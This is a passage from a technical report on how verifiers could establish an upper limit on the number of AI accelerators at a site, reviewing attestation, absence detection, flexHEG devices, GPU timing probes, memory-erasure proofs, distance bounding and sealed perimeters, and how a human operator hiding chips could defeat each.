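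A more recent design has the same dependence. Hsu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ESAU*, address owners who manage their devices through a cloud service that they don't fully trust. The owner sets up each device, registers it with the service and later selects the registered devices to check. The service arranges these in a tree and sends the request down. Each device computes a tag, a short value that depends on its software and a secret key, and waits a limited time for tags from the devices below it. It combines them bit by bit with the exclusive-or operation:

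$$t = t_1 \oplus t_2 \oplus \cdots \oplus t_m.$$

The combined tag is no longer than a single device's tag. The server recomputes the tag of every device named in the message, combines them in the same way and compares the result with the tag it received. If a device doesn't answer in time, its parent sends the report without it, and the owner can find out which device failed. An unregistered accelerator never receives a request, and the server has no key for computing its tag.

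*slimIoT* (Ammar, Washha and colleagues, 2018) shows the dependence especially clearly. The verifier announces the number of devices, *n*, and each device sets the bit at its own position in an *n*-bit string to 1. A zero means that an expected device has not confirmed its presence, but the string has no position for an unexpected device.

The formal definitions follow the same pattern. Ahmadi and colleagues call a set of results correct if, for every device *p* in a set *P*, the reported status of *p* matches its real status at some time in the interval. In a looser version, only the "healthy" results have to match. The definition doesn't require *P* to contain every device in the building. A fuller report would also map the connections between devices, but the review found no protocol that provides one. Such a map would help a verifier check how the declared chips are wired together, but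 it would cover only devices that attest.

The efficiency gain for an AI site is also probably small. These protocols save battery power and radio traffic on sensors, but a data center can easily send 10,000 separate reports. Combining the reports into one pass-or-fail result would mostly discard detail that the verifier might want.

### Absence detection

Part of this literature deals with "absence detection", which means detecting that a known device has gone missing. It does not establish that non-participating hardware is absent.

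Ibrahim, Sadeghi and colleagues (2016) designed *DARPA*, a protocol unrelated to the US defense agency of that name, to detect a thief who captures a sensor, extracts its keys and puts it back. They assume that such an attack puts the device out of action for a while, so every device sends out a regular signal, or heartbeat, which every other device checks and logs. A device whose heartbeat fails to arrive comes under suspicion.

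With *n* devices this takes on the order of *n*<sup>2</sup> messages per period, or about 100 million for 10,000 devices. *Scalable Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks for Embedded Devices in Mesh Networks* (Kohnhäuser, Gabmeyer and colleagues, 2017) reduced the number to the order of *n* with a protocol called SCAP, or SCAPI in later work. One leader device issues a new secret in each period, and a device can obtain it only by proving that it has the previous one. A device that misses a period therefore can't obtain any later secret.

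Kohnhäuser and colleagues also explain that no such protocol can use fewer messages than this, because each device must send or receive at least one to show that it is present. That works for devices whose owner wants them to count as present, but the operator of the locked hall wants its 400 chips to go undetected, and nobody expects heartbeats from them.

*PADS* (2018), a protocol for networks whose devices move around, classes each device as healthy, compromised or unknown. The label "unknown" describes the condition of an expected device that the protocol couldn't reach, so it applies only to devices already known to exist.

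Absence detection could still help protect the keys of declared chips at an AI site. Kohnhäuser and colleagues estimate that a physical attack takes hours to weeks in a specialized laboratory. If a declared GPU had to respond every ten minutes, its owner would find it much harder to remove it for a week and extract the key unnoticed. Absence detection would also reveal that a GPU had been moved to another site if the move interrupted its connection for long enough.

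These sensor protocols are hard to transfer to AI chips because they assume that the attacker is an outsider and trust the party that sets up the devices. Under a cap on accelerators, that party is the one under suspicion. The protocol by Kohnhäuser and colleagues requires at least one device that the attacker has not physically compromised, but an operator who owns the whole building has access to all of them. The verifier would therefore have to issue the heartbeats itself, from equipment that the operator can't open. It would also need a procedure for repairs, since an honest operator will have GPUs offline every week, and each return to service is an opportunity to substitute a different device.

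### Chips that connect only to approved peers

In mutual attestation, two devices check each other before they exchange data. If every AI chip had to do this, an undeclared chip could not simply join a declared cluster. The proposals for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, develop this idea in the most detail. A flexHEG puts one or more accelerators in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that checks how they are used. In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the accelerators passes through a component called an interlock.

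Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how such devices would form a cluster:

1. The user declares which devices may send data to which others, giving an ID for each.
2. Each guarantee processor picks out the devices to which it will send data.
3. It obtains their public keys, either from an outside authority that must approve the connection or from a local table, typically supplied by the manufacturer.
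4. It generates a random session key for its outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key with the public key of each approved recipient and sends it to them.
6. The recipients decrypt the session key and can check that the sender has approval too.
7. They load the session key into the hardware that decrypts incoming data.

The protocol checks keys, and an authority could demand a fresh attestation report before approving a key. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, would take only about 3% of an H100's computing power.

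A device without an approved private key can't read the encrypted traffic. If the authority approves 1,000 devices for a training run, a 1,001st can't take part over the encrypted links. This upper limit is consistent with the silent-chip argument, because a switched-off GPU in the loading area doesn't affect the evidence about the links or make the claim about them false.

The limit rests on the physical assumptions that no data bypasses the interlock and that the keys stay inside the enclosures. Petrie and Aarne think that nation-state attackers could probably defeat the best current enclosures, though they find the cost per device hard to estimate. The limit also counts devices rather than chips, and one guarantee processor may manage several accelerators. If each enclosure holds eight, 1,000 approved devices contain 8,000 accelerators, so the verifier has to know what was inside each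 enclosure when it was sealed.

The protocol does not restrict accelerators without guarantee processors. The 400 GPUs in the locked hall can exchange data through ordinary switches and never request a key. Such GPUs will be plentiful for some time. Petrie and Aarne estimate that flexHEGs built into new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, from when the manufacturer starts work, to displace other accelerators in frontier AI development. Add-on versions could arrive sooner. Hidden chips that do have guarantee processors could also form a cluster unobserved if they used the local table in step 3, but not if they needed outside approval to connect, because the request would reveal them.

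Hidden chips can also receive data indirectly. A useful AI system has to accept inputs and release outputs, which pass through ordinary host computers and networks. Once data leaves the encrypted links in readable form, the operator can copy it to the locked hall.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests small, low-bandwidth clusters, which would restrict this traffic. The weights of a model with 405 billion parameters take up about 810 gigabytes, which a link of one gigabit per second can carry in 1.8 hours. That is far too slow for a training method that exchanges this much data at every step, but fast enough to copy a finished model. That report therefore also considers rules that would stop large models from leaving flexHEG devices unencrypted.

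A flexHEG could require an operating license and stop working unless an authority renewed it, so a hidden device would have to make contact or shut down. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that a state might prove that it had issued no license for a particular device. Other states could then conclude that the device was not running, even if they couldn't inspect it. The same paper says such a proof would probably be technically difficult.

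Licensing comes closest of these proposals to showing absence, because it challenges the assumption that an operator can keep a chip silent and still use it. If an authority has issued only 10,000 licenses, at most 10,000 licensed devices can be running. But this limits only how many devices that need a license can run, not how many exist. It therefore doesn't rule out the boxed GPU, which isn't running, or the 400 ordinary GPUs, which don't need a license.

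These mechanisms are useful even though they can't count chips. If a developer's largest models can run only on approved devices, the GPUs in the locked hall can't join the main training run or run the resulting model. They could still train a separate model, but they would be worth less to their owner, who would have less reason to hide them. A government that mainly fears the theft of powerful models might reasonably prefer this protection to an exact count.

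*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* accepts that motivated actors will always have access to some computing power outside the flexHEG system. To prevent secret data centers, it expects that governments would also have to monitor chip factories and register powerful chips, with inspections and rewards for whistleblowers as further protection.

The table lists what each proposal would establish if it worked as intended, and what a verifier would have to add to conclude that there are "no more than *N* accelerators at this site".

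| Proposal | What it proves | Premise needed for absence |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof about an inventory | The committed list has at most *N* valid entries | The list includes every accelerator at the site |
| Proof of training or inference | The operator carried out the committed computation as declared, within the error rate of any sampling | Every accelerator at the site belongs to a known set that carried out the committed work |
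| Compute accounting | The receipts account for the full stated capacity | The stated capacity includes every accelerator at the site |
| Collective attestation | The expected devices that answered are in the reported condition | The list of expected devices is complete |
| Absence detection | No enrolled device has been out of contact for longer than the permitted time | Every accelerator was enrolled, and nobody has brought in another since |
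| Mutual attestation | Only approved devices can read data on the protected links | Every accelerator, including any in storage, is in an approved device, and the number in each device is known |
| Operating licenses | No more devices of the licensed kind are running than the authority has licensed | Every accelerator needs a license, and none is present without one, even switched off |

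## Checking proposals that measure time, memory or work

Some proposals rely on physical limits, such as memory capacity and the speed of light, instead of lists and keys. An operator can leave a chip off a list, but it can't exceed these limits. The verifier gives the declared hardware a task and times the answers, which doesn't require sensors inside the building. Such a test can work even if the operator has extracted every key. It can also establish a kind of upper limit, but only for the device that takes the test.

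### Timing a GPU to see whether it is busy

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) tested four tasks, or probes, on two NVIDIA GPUs, the H100 and the older T4. In the hardest setting, the operator may have altered both the GPU and its host computer.

The first probe is a proof of work. The GPU searches for an input whose hash falls below a target, and the only known method is to try inputs until one works. The average time therefore depends on how many inputs the GPU can try per second. The verifier can check the answer with a single hash.

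A verifiable delay function instead sets a calculation that extra processors can't speed up. The GPU starts from a number *g* and squares it *T* times modulo a large number *M*, which gives

$$y = g^{2^T} \bmod M.$$

Each squaring needs the result of the one before, and nobody knows a shortcut that works without the factors of *M*. The GPU also returns a short proof, so the verifier doesn't have to repeat the squarings.

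The matrix probe uses matrix multiplication, the main operation in running AI models. The GPU multiplies pairs of large matrices until the hash of a product falls below a target. To check that *C* equals *AB*, the verifier picks a random vector *r* and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes far less computation than multiplying the matrices again. A wrong product has at most a 50% chance of passing one check, so it has at most about a 3% chance of passing five.

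The memory-residency probe tests whether data is still in the GPU's own memory. The verifier places a large block of random data there and, at unpredictable times, asks for a hash that depends on pieces scattered through the block. If the operator has moved the block elsewhere to make room, the GPU must fetch the pieces over a slower connection and replies late.

Monfared and colleagues ran the first three probes on an otherwise idle GPU and then on one that was also running a language model. The mean times were as follows.

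| Probe | GPU | Idle | Also running a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of work | T4 | 19.0 s | 33.3 s or 51.6 s, depending on the model |
| Delay function | T4 | 5.1 s | 6.0 to 9.3 s |
| Matrix multiplication | H100 | 2.3 s | 3.0 to 4.7 s |

The delay function gives the steadiest readings. In one set of 100 runs on an idle T4, the standard deviation was about 0.02 seconds, so a single reading should distinguish 5.1 seconds from 6.0. Proof-of-work times vary much more because they depend on luck. If they follow the exponential distribution that theory predicts, an idle T4 takes over 30 seconds on 21% of puzzles, and one running the larger model does so on 56%. The total variation distance is therefore only about 0.35 per puzzle.

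Monfared and colleagues accordingly add up the times for *n* puzzles, and accept if the total *S<sub>n</sub>* satisfies

$$S_n \leq \frac{\chi^2_{2n,\,1-\alpha}}{2\lambda_{\min}} + n t_0.$$

Here λ<sub>min</sub> is the lowest acceptable rate of solving puzzles, *t*<sub>0</sub> is the network delay, α is the false alarm rate and χ² is a value from a standard statistical table. With 20 puzzles and a false alarm rate of 5%, the limit is about 28 times the idle average, plus the network delay. A T4 running the larger model would pass about 0.5% of the time.

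The verifier in this test checks that the GPU is fast enough, and a system with more hardware can always imitate one with less. A proof of work or a matrix puzzle therefore shows that at least a certain amount of computing power was available. The delay function shows that at least one processor spent time on the chain, and the residency probe shows that at least a certain amount of fast memory held the verifier's data.

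To get an upper limit from any of these, the verifier needs to know the hardware's total capacity. If it knows the most that an H100 can do, and a particular H100 is using nearly all of that on puzzles, then little is left for anything else. But this only bounds the spare capacity of that one GPU and gives no information about GPUs that received no puzzle.

Even that limit assumes that the H100 under test solved the puzzles itself. Monfared and colleagues suggest a fingerprint based on rounding errors, which differ between GPU models but not between two GPUs of the same model. They acknowledge that an operator could pass the work to an identical GPU. This is a serious loophole for an operator with a locked hall, because hidden H100s there could solve the puzzles while the declared ones worked on something secret.

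The slowdowns are also a poor measure of how much secret work a GPU is doing. A Llama-2 model using 12 GB of memory slowed the delay function by 18%, while a Qwen2.5 model using 9 GB slowed it by 80%, because the models rely on different parts of the chip. Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as indicators rather than proofs. They set no formal thresholds and leave the false alarm and miss rates to later work.

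### Filling a memory so that nothing else fits

Memory is easier to account for than computing power. In a proof of secure erasure, the verifier fills a device with random data and then asks for randomly chosen blocks. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that has kept all of it has no room for anything else. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to Perito and Tsudik, who wanted to remove malware from small devices such as sensors before installing new software.

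This is probably the closest thing computing has to a proof of absence. If a device can hold *K* bits and is holding at least *D* bits of the verifier's data, then

$$\text{space for anything else} \leq K - D.$$

The queries give a lower limit on *D*, and the known capacity *K* turns it into an upper limit on everything else.

Take an accelerator with 100 GB of memory whose operator secretly keeps 1 GB free. Each query has a 1% chance of asking for a block that the device discarded. The device could guess the block, but the chance of guessing 256 random bits is negligible. If the device keeps a fraction *f* free, its chance of passing *r* independent queries is about

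$$(1-f)^r.$$

With *f* = 1%, the device still has a 37% chance of passing 100 queries. The table gives the number of queries needed for a 99% chance of catching it.

| Fraction kept free | Amount in a 100 GB memory | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 GB | 44 |
| 5% | 5 GB | 90 |
| 1% | 1 GB | 459 |
| 0.1% | 100 MB | 4,603 |

The replies to 459 queries add up to less than 15 kilobytes, so the checking is cheap once the memory is full.

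A cheating device might do something cleverer than discard whole blocks, such as storing combinations of them. Bursuc and colleagues prove a limit that covers every such strategy, however much computing power the device has. Let the memory contain *m* blocks of *w* bits, and let the device keep *y* bits free, where *y* is at least *m* + *w*. Then

$$\Pr[\text{pass}] \leq \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\left\lceil \frac{y-m-w+1}{w} \right\rceil\right)^r + m(m+1)\,2^{-w}.$$

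For large memories, this subtracts about 1/*w* from the fraction kept free. With blocks of 256 bits, a device that keeps 1% free counts as keeping about 0.6%. The verifier then needs about 750 queries instead of 459, which is still very few.

Sending enough data to fill a large memory can be slow, so Bursuc and colleagues also give a version in which the verifier sends only a short seed. The device uses the seed to compute a network of hashes, called labels, each of which depends on earlier ones. It keeps only labels that would take a long chain of hashes to recompute, so a device that discards one can't rebuild it before the deadline. In their example, a device with 100 KB of memory tries to keep 6 KB free. After 112 queries, its chance of success is below 0.1%, provided it doesn't guess when it uses the hash function or answers a query.

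The verifier must also know the device's capacity. If the operator has added a memory module or attached a disk that the verifier doesn't know about, the device can store all the random data and still have free space. The value of *K* is therefore an assumption about the physical hardware, which the verifier can't check through the queries.

### When another device can help

Suppose the verifier fills the memories of all 10,000 declared chips with random data, and the operator has 400 chips of the same size in the locked hall. The operator can move 4% of the data to the hidden chips, which frees 4% of the declared memory. If the operator deleted that data instead, 113 queries would give a 99% chance of detecting the loss. But with the hidden chips, a declared chip can fetch any missing block before it answers. Every answer will then be correct, however many queries the verifier sends, and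 the only sign of cheating will be a short delay.

The hidden chips act as helper devices, which are hardware outside the device under test that computes or stores data for it. Trujillo-Rasua (2019), in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers*, proves that security depends on how close such a helper can be to the verifier. The proof uses a standard symbolic model of security, in which attackers can read, block and change messages but can't break the cryptography.

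Without a minimum distance between the device and any helper, no protocol can prove that the device has erased its memory. In any run where the verifier accepts the erasure, a helper in the same place as the device could replace it. The device would give the helper its secret keys and then do nothing, while the helper sent and received every message the device would have, at the same times. As with the silent chips, the verifier's view would be the same in both situations, so it would accept even though the device had erased nothing.

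For any minimum distance greater than zero, Trujillo-Rasua gives a protocol that works in this model:

1. The device and the verifier exchange nonces, and the verifier authenticates itself with a key that they share.
2. The verifier starts a clock and sends a new random challenge.
3. The device immediately returns a hash of the key, the nonces and the challenge.
4. The verifier accepts only if the hash is correct and arrives within a time limit Δ.

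No signal travels faster than light, whose speed is *c*, so whoever sent the reply was at a distance of at most

$$d = \frac{c\,\Delta}{2}.$$

If every possible helper is too far away to have supplied the reply in the time it took, the reply must have come from the device itself. Security researchers call this distance bounding.

The symbolic model ignores memory size, so it misses a weakness that Bursuc and colleagues point out, which is that a device could pass the detailed version of Trujillo-Rasua's protocol while discarding any data that later challenges can no longer reach. Their own model covers this case. It gives the helper unlimited memory and computing power and lets it rewrite the device's memory before every query, but the helper can't act between a query and its reply. The limits in the previous section hold even against this helper.

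Earlier protocols needed the device to be completely isolated during the test, for example by jamming radio signals or putting it in a metal enclosure. The protocol by Bursuc and colleagues only needs the connection to any helper to be slow enough. That is a considerable improvement, but ruling out a nearby helper requires a very short time limit. Light travels 300 meters in a microsecond, so each microsecond allowed for a reply lets a helper be another 150 meters away. If the locked hall is 100 meters away, the time limit must be below 0.67 microseconds, including the time to read the memory and pass the reply through any network equipment.

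The clock also has to be beside the device. A verifier that sends its queries over the internet and allows ten milliseconds for a reply can't rule out a helper 1,500 kilometers away.

### Wiping an AI server

*Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, describes early experiments with secure erasure on AI hardware. The company Amodo Design tested the seed-based method of Bursuc and colleagues on a server with NVIDIA H200 GPUs. The seed reduces network traffic but requires a lot of computation. Filling 130 GiB takes about 4.4 billion labels of 32 bytes each. With one large network of hashes, the server would have to compute about 9.1 trillion labels to produce them, which would take over 60 hours at the speed measured on its main processor.

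Dividing the memory into many small networks greatly reduces the time. For a compute tray of NVIDIA's GB200 system (one of the servers stacked in a rack), Amodo estimates 43 minutes to fill the main memory and the GPU memory. Disks take much longer. Amodo's test drive had an advertised write speed of 4,000 megabytes per second but averaged only about 160 over a complete fill. At that rate, a tray with 15 terabytes of disk could take more than 24 hours. Sending random data from outside instead, over a link of 400 gigabits per second, would take two to three hours for a rack with 500 terabytes of storage, not counting any delay from the disks' write speed.

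Some of the memory can't be wiped, because the server needs software to run the test. Amodo expects to reduce this remainder to less than 1 GiB. The verifier also has to fill all the memory at the same time. Otherwise, the operator could move data from a part that is about to be wiped to a part that has already been wiped. The same trick works between trays if the verifier can't observe the connections between them, and it would also work with the locked hall.

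Amodo assumes a time limit of one millisecond. The server's main processor can compute about 40,900 hashes in that time, too few to rebuild a discarded label, which takes at least 65,536. But light can travel 150 kilometers and back in a millisecond, so the limit doesn't exclude a helper elsewhere on the site. Amodo expects real replies to be much faster, with about 100 nanoseconds to read the memory and a few microseconds for network switches. Even a limit of two microseconds would allow a helper 300 meters away.

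*Notes on Software-Based Compute-Usage Verification* goes further and suggests keeping the memory full throughout a period, so that the GPU can't do any substantial computation. In the simplest version, the verifier fills 99% of the memory with random data at the start and asks for all of it back at the end. For a GPU with about 100 GB of memory and a 0.1 GB per second link, each transfer takes about 17 minutes.

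Between the two transfers, the operator could use the full memory as working space, as long as it restored the original contents in time. Computer scientists call this catalytic computation. The note argues that it probably wouldn't help the operator much, but the argument rests on unproved assumptions about the limits of computation.

A second version occupies the GPU's processor as well as its memory. The GPU fills its memory with data that is slow to compute from a short seed, and the verifier then sends a stream of questions whose answers depend on all of that data. The questions come so quickly that the GPU has little time for other work. The verifier reports the operator if an answer is wrong or takes more than twice as long as it should.

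The operator could try moving some of the data to disk, or some of the calculation to the computer's main processor. At the note's rounded speed for an H100 server, fetching 1 GB from disk takes about a tenth of a second, and the author thinks a suitable deadline could expose this. The author is less confident about detecting use of the main processor, and has not checked whether the scheme works on a real H100. The author warns that the note probably contains major errors and calls the protocol very brittle. The note leaves the case of several GPUs for later, so its analysis does not cover a helper in the locked hall. The author also mentions that checking whether GPUs are hot is a much simpler way to verify that they are idle.

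Larger verification designs use memory tests in a supporting role. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute working paper by Cankaya, relies mainly on network taps and adds memory wipes as a defense against evasion. Physical security, including guards, access controls and wiring inspections, is a prerequisite for the design.

In such a system, a wipe can stop an operator from keeping a forbidden model on the declared machines from one inspection to the next. The 400 hidden chips would weaken even this protection, because the operator could copy a model to the locked hall before the wipe and bring it back afterward, unless the taps covered the connection. At 100 GB each, the chips can hold 40 TB, enough for 49 copies of an 810 GB model.

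### Why timing cannot establish a position

One clock can limit a device's distance, but clocks in several places can't establish its exact position if several dishonest devices work together. The verifier therefore can't use them to confirm that every reply came from a declared rack and not from a helper next door. *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues, 2010) reports that Chandran, Goyal, Moriarty and Ostrovsky proved in 2009 that this limit applies to every protocol. The verifiers can't distinguish an honest device at the claimed position from a group of devices that are all somewhere else, even if some calculations are assumed to be too hard for the attackers.

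The attack is easiest to follow on a straight line, with a verifier at each end and the claimed position between them. The verifiers time their messages to reach that position at the same moment. An honest device there combines the two messages and immediately sends its answer to both verifiers.

Now suppose that there is no device at the claimed position, but one dishonest device to its left and another to its right.

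1. Each dishonest device receives the message from the nearer verifier early. It keeps a copy and forwards the message to its partner.
2. The message from the left-hand verifier passes the claimed position and continues to the device on the right. It arrives exactly when an honest answer sent from the claimed position would have passed that point.
3. The device on the right already has the other message, so it can compute the answer and send it to the right-hand verifier, where it arrives on time.
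4. The device on the left does the same in the other direction.

Both verifiers receive the correct answer at the correct time, although no device is at the expected location. This assumes that the calculation takes almost no time, as the verifiers also expect of an honest device. Distance bounding still works in a limited sense, since each verifier can conclude that some device was close enough to answer it in time, but neither can tell whether both answers came from the same device.

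The attack requires each device to both keep a message and forward it, so the 2009 paper also gives protocols that are secure if the attackers can't store all the information they receive. Buhrman and colleagues consider this assumption relatively hard to justify in practice. It is also nearly circular when used to support a claim of absence, because it assumes a limit on the attackers' hardware, which is more or less what the verifier is trying to establish.

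Buhrman and colleagues proved that attackers who share a large supply of entangled particles (particles whose measurements are linked even at a distance) can defeat any scheme that relies on quantum messages, even though nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. A secure scheme exists if the attackers share no entanglement. Their chance of passing one round is then at most about 89%, so their chance of passing 40 rounds is below 1%. But this scheme also relies on an assumption about what the operator has.

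A rough distance estimate can help check a rough claim, such as that an exported chip is still in a certain country. It is much less useful within a single site, where the locked hall may share a wall with a declared one.

### What timing can replace

A verifier can use timing instead of completely isolating the device under test from outside signals. It then only has to know that no helper is within *c*Δ/2 of its clock, where *c* is the speed of light and Δ is the time limit. With a limit of 0.2 microseconds, that means searching everything within 30 meters, including the floors above and below. The search is still necessary because Trujillo-Rasua's first theorem shows that no protocol can do without a minimum distance.

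Timed erasure also reduces the need to trust the device's keys and software. If the verifier knows the capacity of a GB200 tray and has excluded nearby helpers, correct and timely replies would show that almost all of the tray's memory contains the verifier's data. Timed erasure gives this guarantee even if the operator has replaced all the firmware, which attestation can't do.

Neither benefit extends to a device that doesn't take the test. Even if the verifier wiped all 10,000 declared chips at once, with perfect clocks, the boxed GPU in the loading area would not affect any of the replies. As with compute accounting, a limit for the whole site would require a total that already includes the hidden chips.

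The order of the checks therefore matters. If inspectors have already searched the halls and made sure nothing can enter unrecorded, they know which devices are present, how much data each can store, and how far away the nearest outside device that could help them is. A timed wipe can then support a strong statement about what those devices contain. If the wipe comes before the search, hardware in the locked hall may have produced the correct reply.

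## What a sealed perimeter must guarantee

Inspectors can set an upper limit on a site's accelerators without sending any cryptographic challenges if they search the site, count the accelerators they find, and then control and record everything that enters. The site then has a sealed perimeter, a boundary whose contents inspectors surveyed at the start and which nothing has since crossed unrecorded.

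This arrangement passes the silent-chip test. Any extra GPU was either inside during the survey or came through the boundary later, and an inspector can see a switched-off GPU as easily as a running one. But the limit now depends on assumptions about walls, doors and people, so the verifier has to know what those assumptions are and what happens if one of them is false.

### Deriving the limit

Nobody can manufacture an accelerator in a data hall, so the number inside changes only when one crosses the boundary. Let *n*<sub>0</sub> be the true number at closing, and let *e*(*t*) and *x*(*t*) be the true numbers that have entered and left by time *t*. The number inside is then

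$$n(t) = n_0 + e(t) - x(t).$$

The verifier knows only its records, which show *s* accelerators in the survey, *E*(*t*) entries and *X*(*t*) exits. To get from the records to a limit, it needs three premises:

1. The survey at closing was complete, so *n*<sub>0</sub> ≤ *s*.
2. The door records omit no entry and invent no exit, so *e*(*t*) ≤ *E*(*t*) and *x*(*t*) ≥ *X*(*t*).
3. The boundary and its records have had no gap between closing and time *t*.

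Together they give

$$n(t) \leq s + E(t) - X(t).$$

The claim "never more than *N*" is true if the right-hand side stays at or below *N* for the whole period. If the claim counts processors above a performance limit, the limit should apply to the highest performance the hardware can reach. Otherwise a firmware update could push a chip over the limit without anything crossing the boundary.

Suppose the cap is 10,000 accelerators and inspectors count 9,960 on 1 March. On 20 March a truck delivers 64 replacements and takes away 64 faulty accelerators. If the replacements go in an hour before the faulty ones come out, the total is 10,024 for that hour, and the operator has broken the cap even though the total is back to 9,960 by the end of the day. An operator near its limit therefore has to take the faulty accelerators out first.

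If the survey misses the locked hall, the true number of chips will be 400 above the recorded number for the whole period. The door records will never correct this, because those chips never cross the boundary. (The section on inspections covers how inspectors can search a site by sampling and how much doubt that leaves.) The door records must also begin before the survey does, and inspectors should seal each hall as they finish it so that staff can't move chips into it afterward.

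Mistakes in recording what enters and leaves accumulate. If one GPU enters unrecorded each day from 1 March to 31 May, the site gains 92 unrecorded GPUs. An unrecorded exit does no harm to this claim, because the site then holds fewer GPUs than the record shows. A false exit does harm it. If a crate labeled as eight GPUs leaves the site empty, the recorded total falls by eight although no GPUs have left, so eight more can enter without pushing the record above its earlier total.

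A gap in the records can be much worse, because nothing limits what may have happened during it. Fifty servers with eight GPUs each would fit in one truck, so an operator could bring in 400 chips in a single unwatched night. Inspectors can survey the site again the next morning and have a valid limit from then on, but the survey can't show what happened overnight, since the operator may have brought chips in and taken them out again. An accurate certificate would then cover only the periods before the gap and after the new survey.

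### Seals and enclosures

Most sites have doors and hatches that nobody needs for months, and posting a guard at each would be expensive. Tamper-evident seals can cover these openings instead. A seal should show a later inspector if someone has opened the door, though it doesn't stop them from opening it. If inspectors find the same seal intact on 1 March and 31 May, that supports the continuity premise for the three months in between.

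That conclusion assumes that nobody can open the seal and restore it, or replace it with a copy. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes one way to make copying hard. The verifier embeds the electronics of its own devices in transparent resin full of reflective particles and records the particles' exact positions. A door seal could use the same principle. As MIRI notes, the resin can reveal only tampering after manufacture.

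A broken seal shows that somebody may have opened the door, but not what came through it. The verifier then has to survey the area behind the door again, even if a cleaner broke the seal by accident.

Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident enclosures for the verifier's monitoring devices, with routine inspections of a random sample. Sampling suits that purpose if a cheat would have to open many enclosures to gain anything, but at a perimeter, opening one door is enough. An inspector who checks ten of a site's 40 sealed doors at random has only a 25% chance of examining the one broken seal. Inspectors should therefore check every seal on the boundary.

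### Tying each key to a device inside

The verifier can tally objects without using keys. But it will often want to use attestation to identify the chips it has counted, which requires that every key used to sign a response belong to a device inside the perimeter.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025) points out that attestation certifies what code is running but not where. A machine in hall B could pass the verifier's challenge to a chip in another city and return that chip's report, which would be genuine, fresh and correctly signed. The verifier would then wrongly conclude that the chip was in hall B. Someone with physical access can also compromise the keys of commercial attestation systems, so it matters who can reach the machine.

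The scheme that Rezabek and colleagues propose, called Data Center Execution Assurance, ties a report to a facility by combining two sources of trust. The processor's maker vouches for the processor. The data center's owner vouches for a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in the server that stores and signs hashes of the software the server has started. On a server that a customer rents whole, the scheme works as follows:

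1. As the server starts, the processor measures the host software and the TPM stores the hashes.
2. The server creates a signing key that works only while those hashes match the approved software. The TPM signs the public half of this key.
3. A protected virtual machine, whose memory the host software can't read, puts a hash of the public key into its own attestation report.
4. The verifier sends a nonce and receives both the report and a signed statement from the TPM side. It checks that the report names the right key and that the two sets of measurements agree. It then follows the TPM's certificate back to the data center's owner.

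Two servers with the same software produce the same measurements, so matching measurements alone don't identify a machine. The certificate identifies it, and the named key shows the report came from the same place. Rezabek and colleagues prove that an attacker who controls all the host software can't pass off a report from another machine, and they built a prototype with Intel processors on Google Cloud. Covering accelerators would also require tying each GPU's key to its server.

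The proof assumes that nobody tampers with the hardware in the building and that the owner certifies TPMs honestly. These assumptions are fairly reasonable for a cloud company, because the damage to its reputation from attacking its own customers would probably outweigh any gain. Under a cap, the owner may be the operator under suspicion, so the verifier or somebody it trusts would have to certify the TPMs and make sure they stay in their servers.

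Rezabek and colleagues suggest something similar for hardware outside the cloud, in which a certifying authority relies on tamper-evident enclosures and records of intrusions. The perimeter then provides the evidence of where the hardware is, and the signature conveys that evidence to people who aren't there.

Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* uses "proof of cloud" to mean any cryptographic evidence that a protected workload runs in a known facility. Flashbots runs blockchain services on protected virtual machines, so its users have good reason to ask who has physical access to the hardware. Several simpler versions of proof of cloud amount to signed lists.

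*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, from Intel (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), defines a signed statement that the platform with a given identifier belongs to a named owner. Bronk et al. write that the statement is only as trustworthy as its signer. The format has no way to revoke a single statement, and Intel's software gives each one a lifetime of five years by default. When a machine changes hands, they recommend a factory reset, which gives the machine a new identifier that the old statement doesn't match. Flashbots calls such schemes a snapshot of the supply chain, because a machine that leaves without a reset can still pass as the provider's.

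Google already offers a check of this kind. Its *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* shows customers how to take a platform's identifier from a report and look it up in a public registry. The sample entry gives a region, "us-central1", and the date Google last provisioned the machine's certificates. Flashbots has added the lookup to its own verification software but would prefer Intel's format, because any provider could adopt that format.

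zkVerify (2025), a member of the Proof of Cloud Alliance, describes a third list, a public registry that links hardware identifiers to verified facilities. Several members check and sign each entry, and no member can change one alone, so the registry doesn't depend on trusting one company. Rival states could use the same rule for a joint register of TPMs.

A region is far too coarse and five years is far too long for the claim about halls A to D. All of these lists also cover only machines that somebody has enrolled.

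### What attestation adds inside the perimeter

With the perimeter limiting the number of chips, the verifier can use attestation for things that a count misses.

If a technician replaces an old GPU with a much faster one, the processor count doesn't change. A verifier that recorded every chip's key during the survey would notice the substitution, because the new chip would sign with a different key. The attestation report also gives the chip's model, so the verifier can check it against the list of models in the claim without opening each server. An inspector could read the model from a label instead, but labels are easier to forge than signatures.

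The verifier can keep a list of keys alongside the tally, updating it as chips cross the boundary. If a report from inside is signed with an unlisted key, either a chip came in unrecorded or somebody relayed the report from elsewhere. In both cases one of the premises has failed, and the verifier knows where to start looking. This check is better at catching mistakes than careful concealment. If reports signed with a listed key stop, the chip is also worth inspecting, although it may simply be broken.

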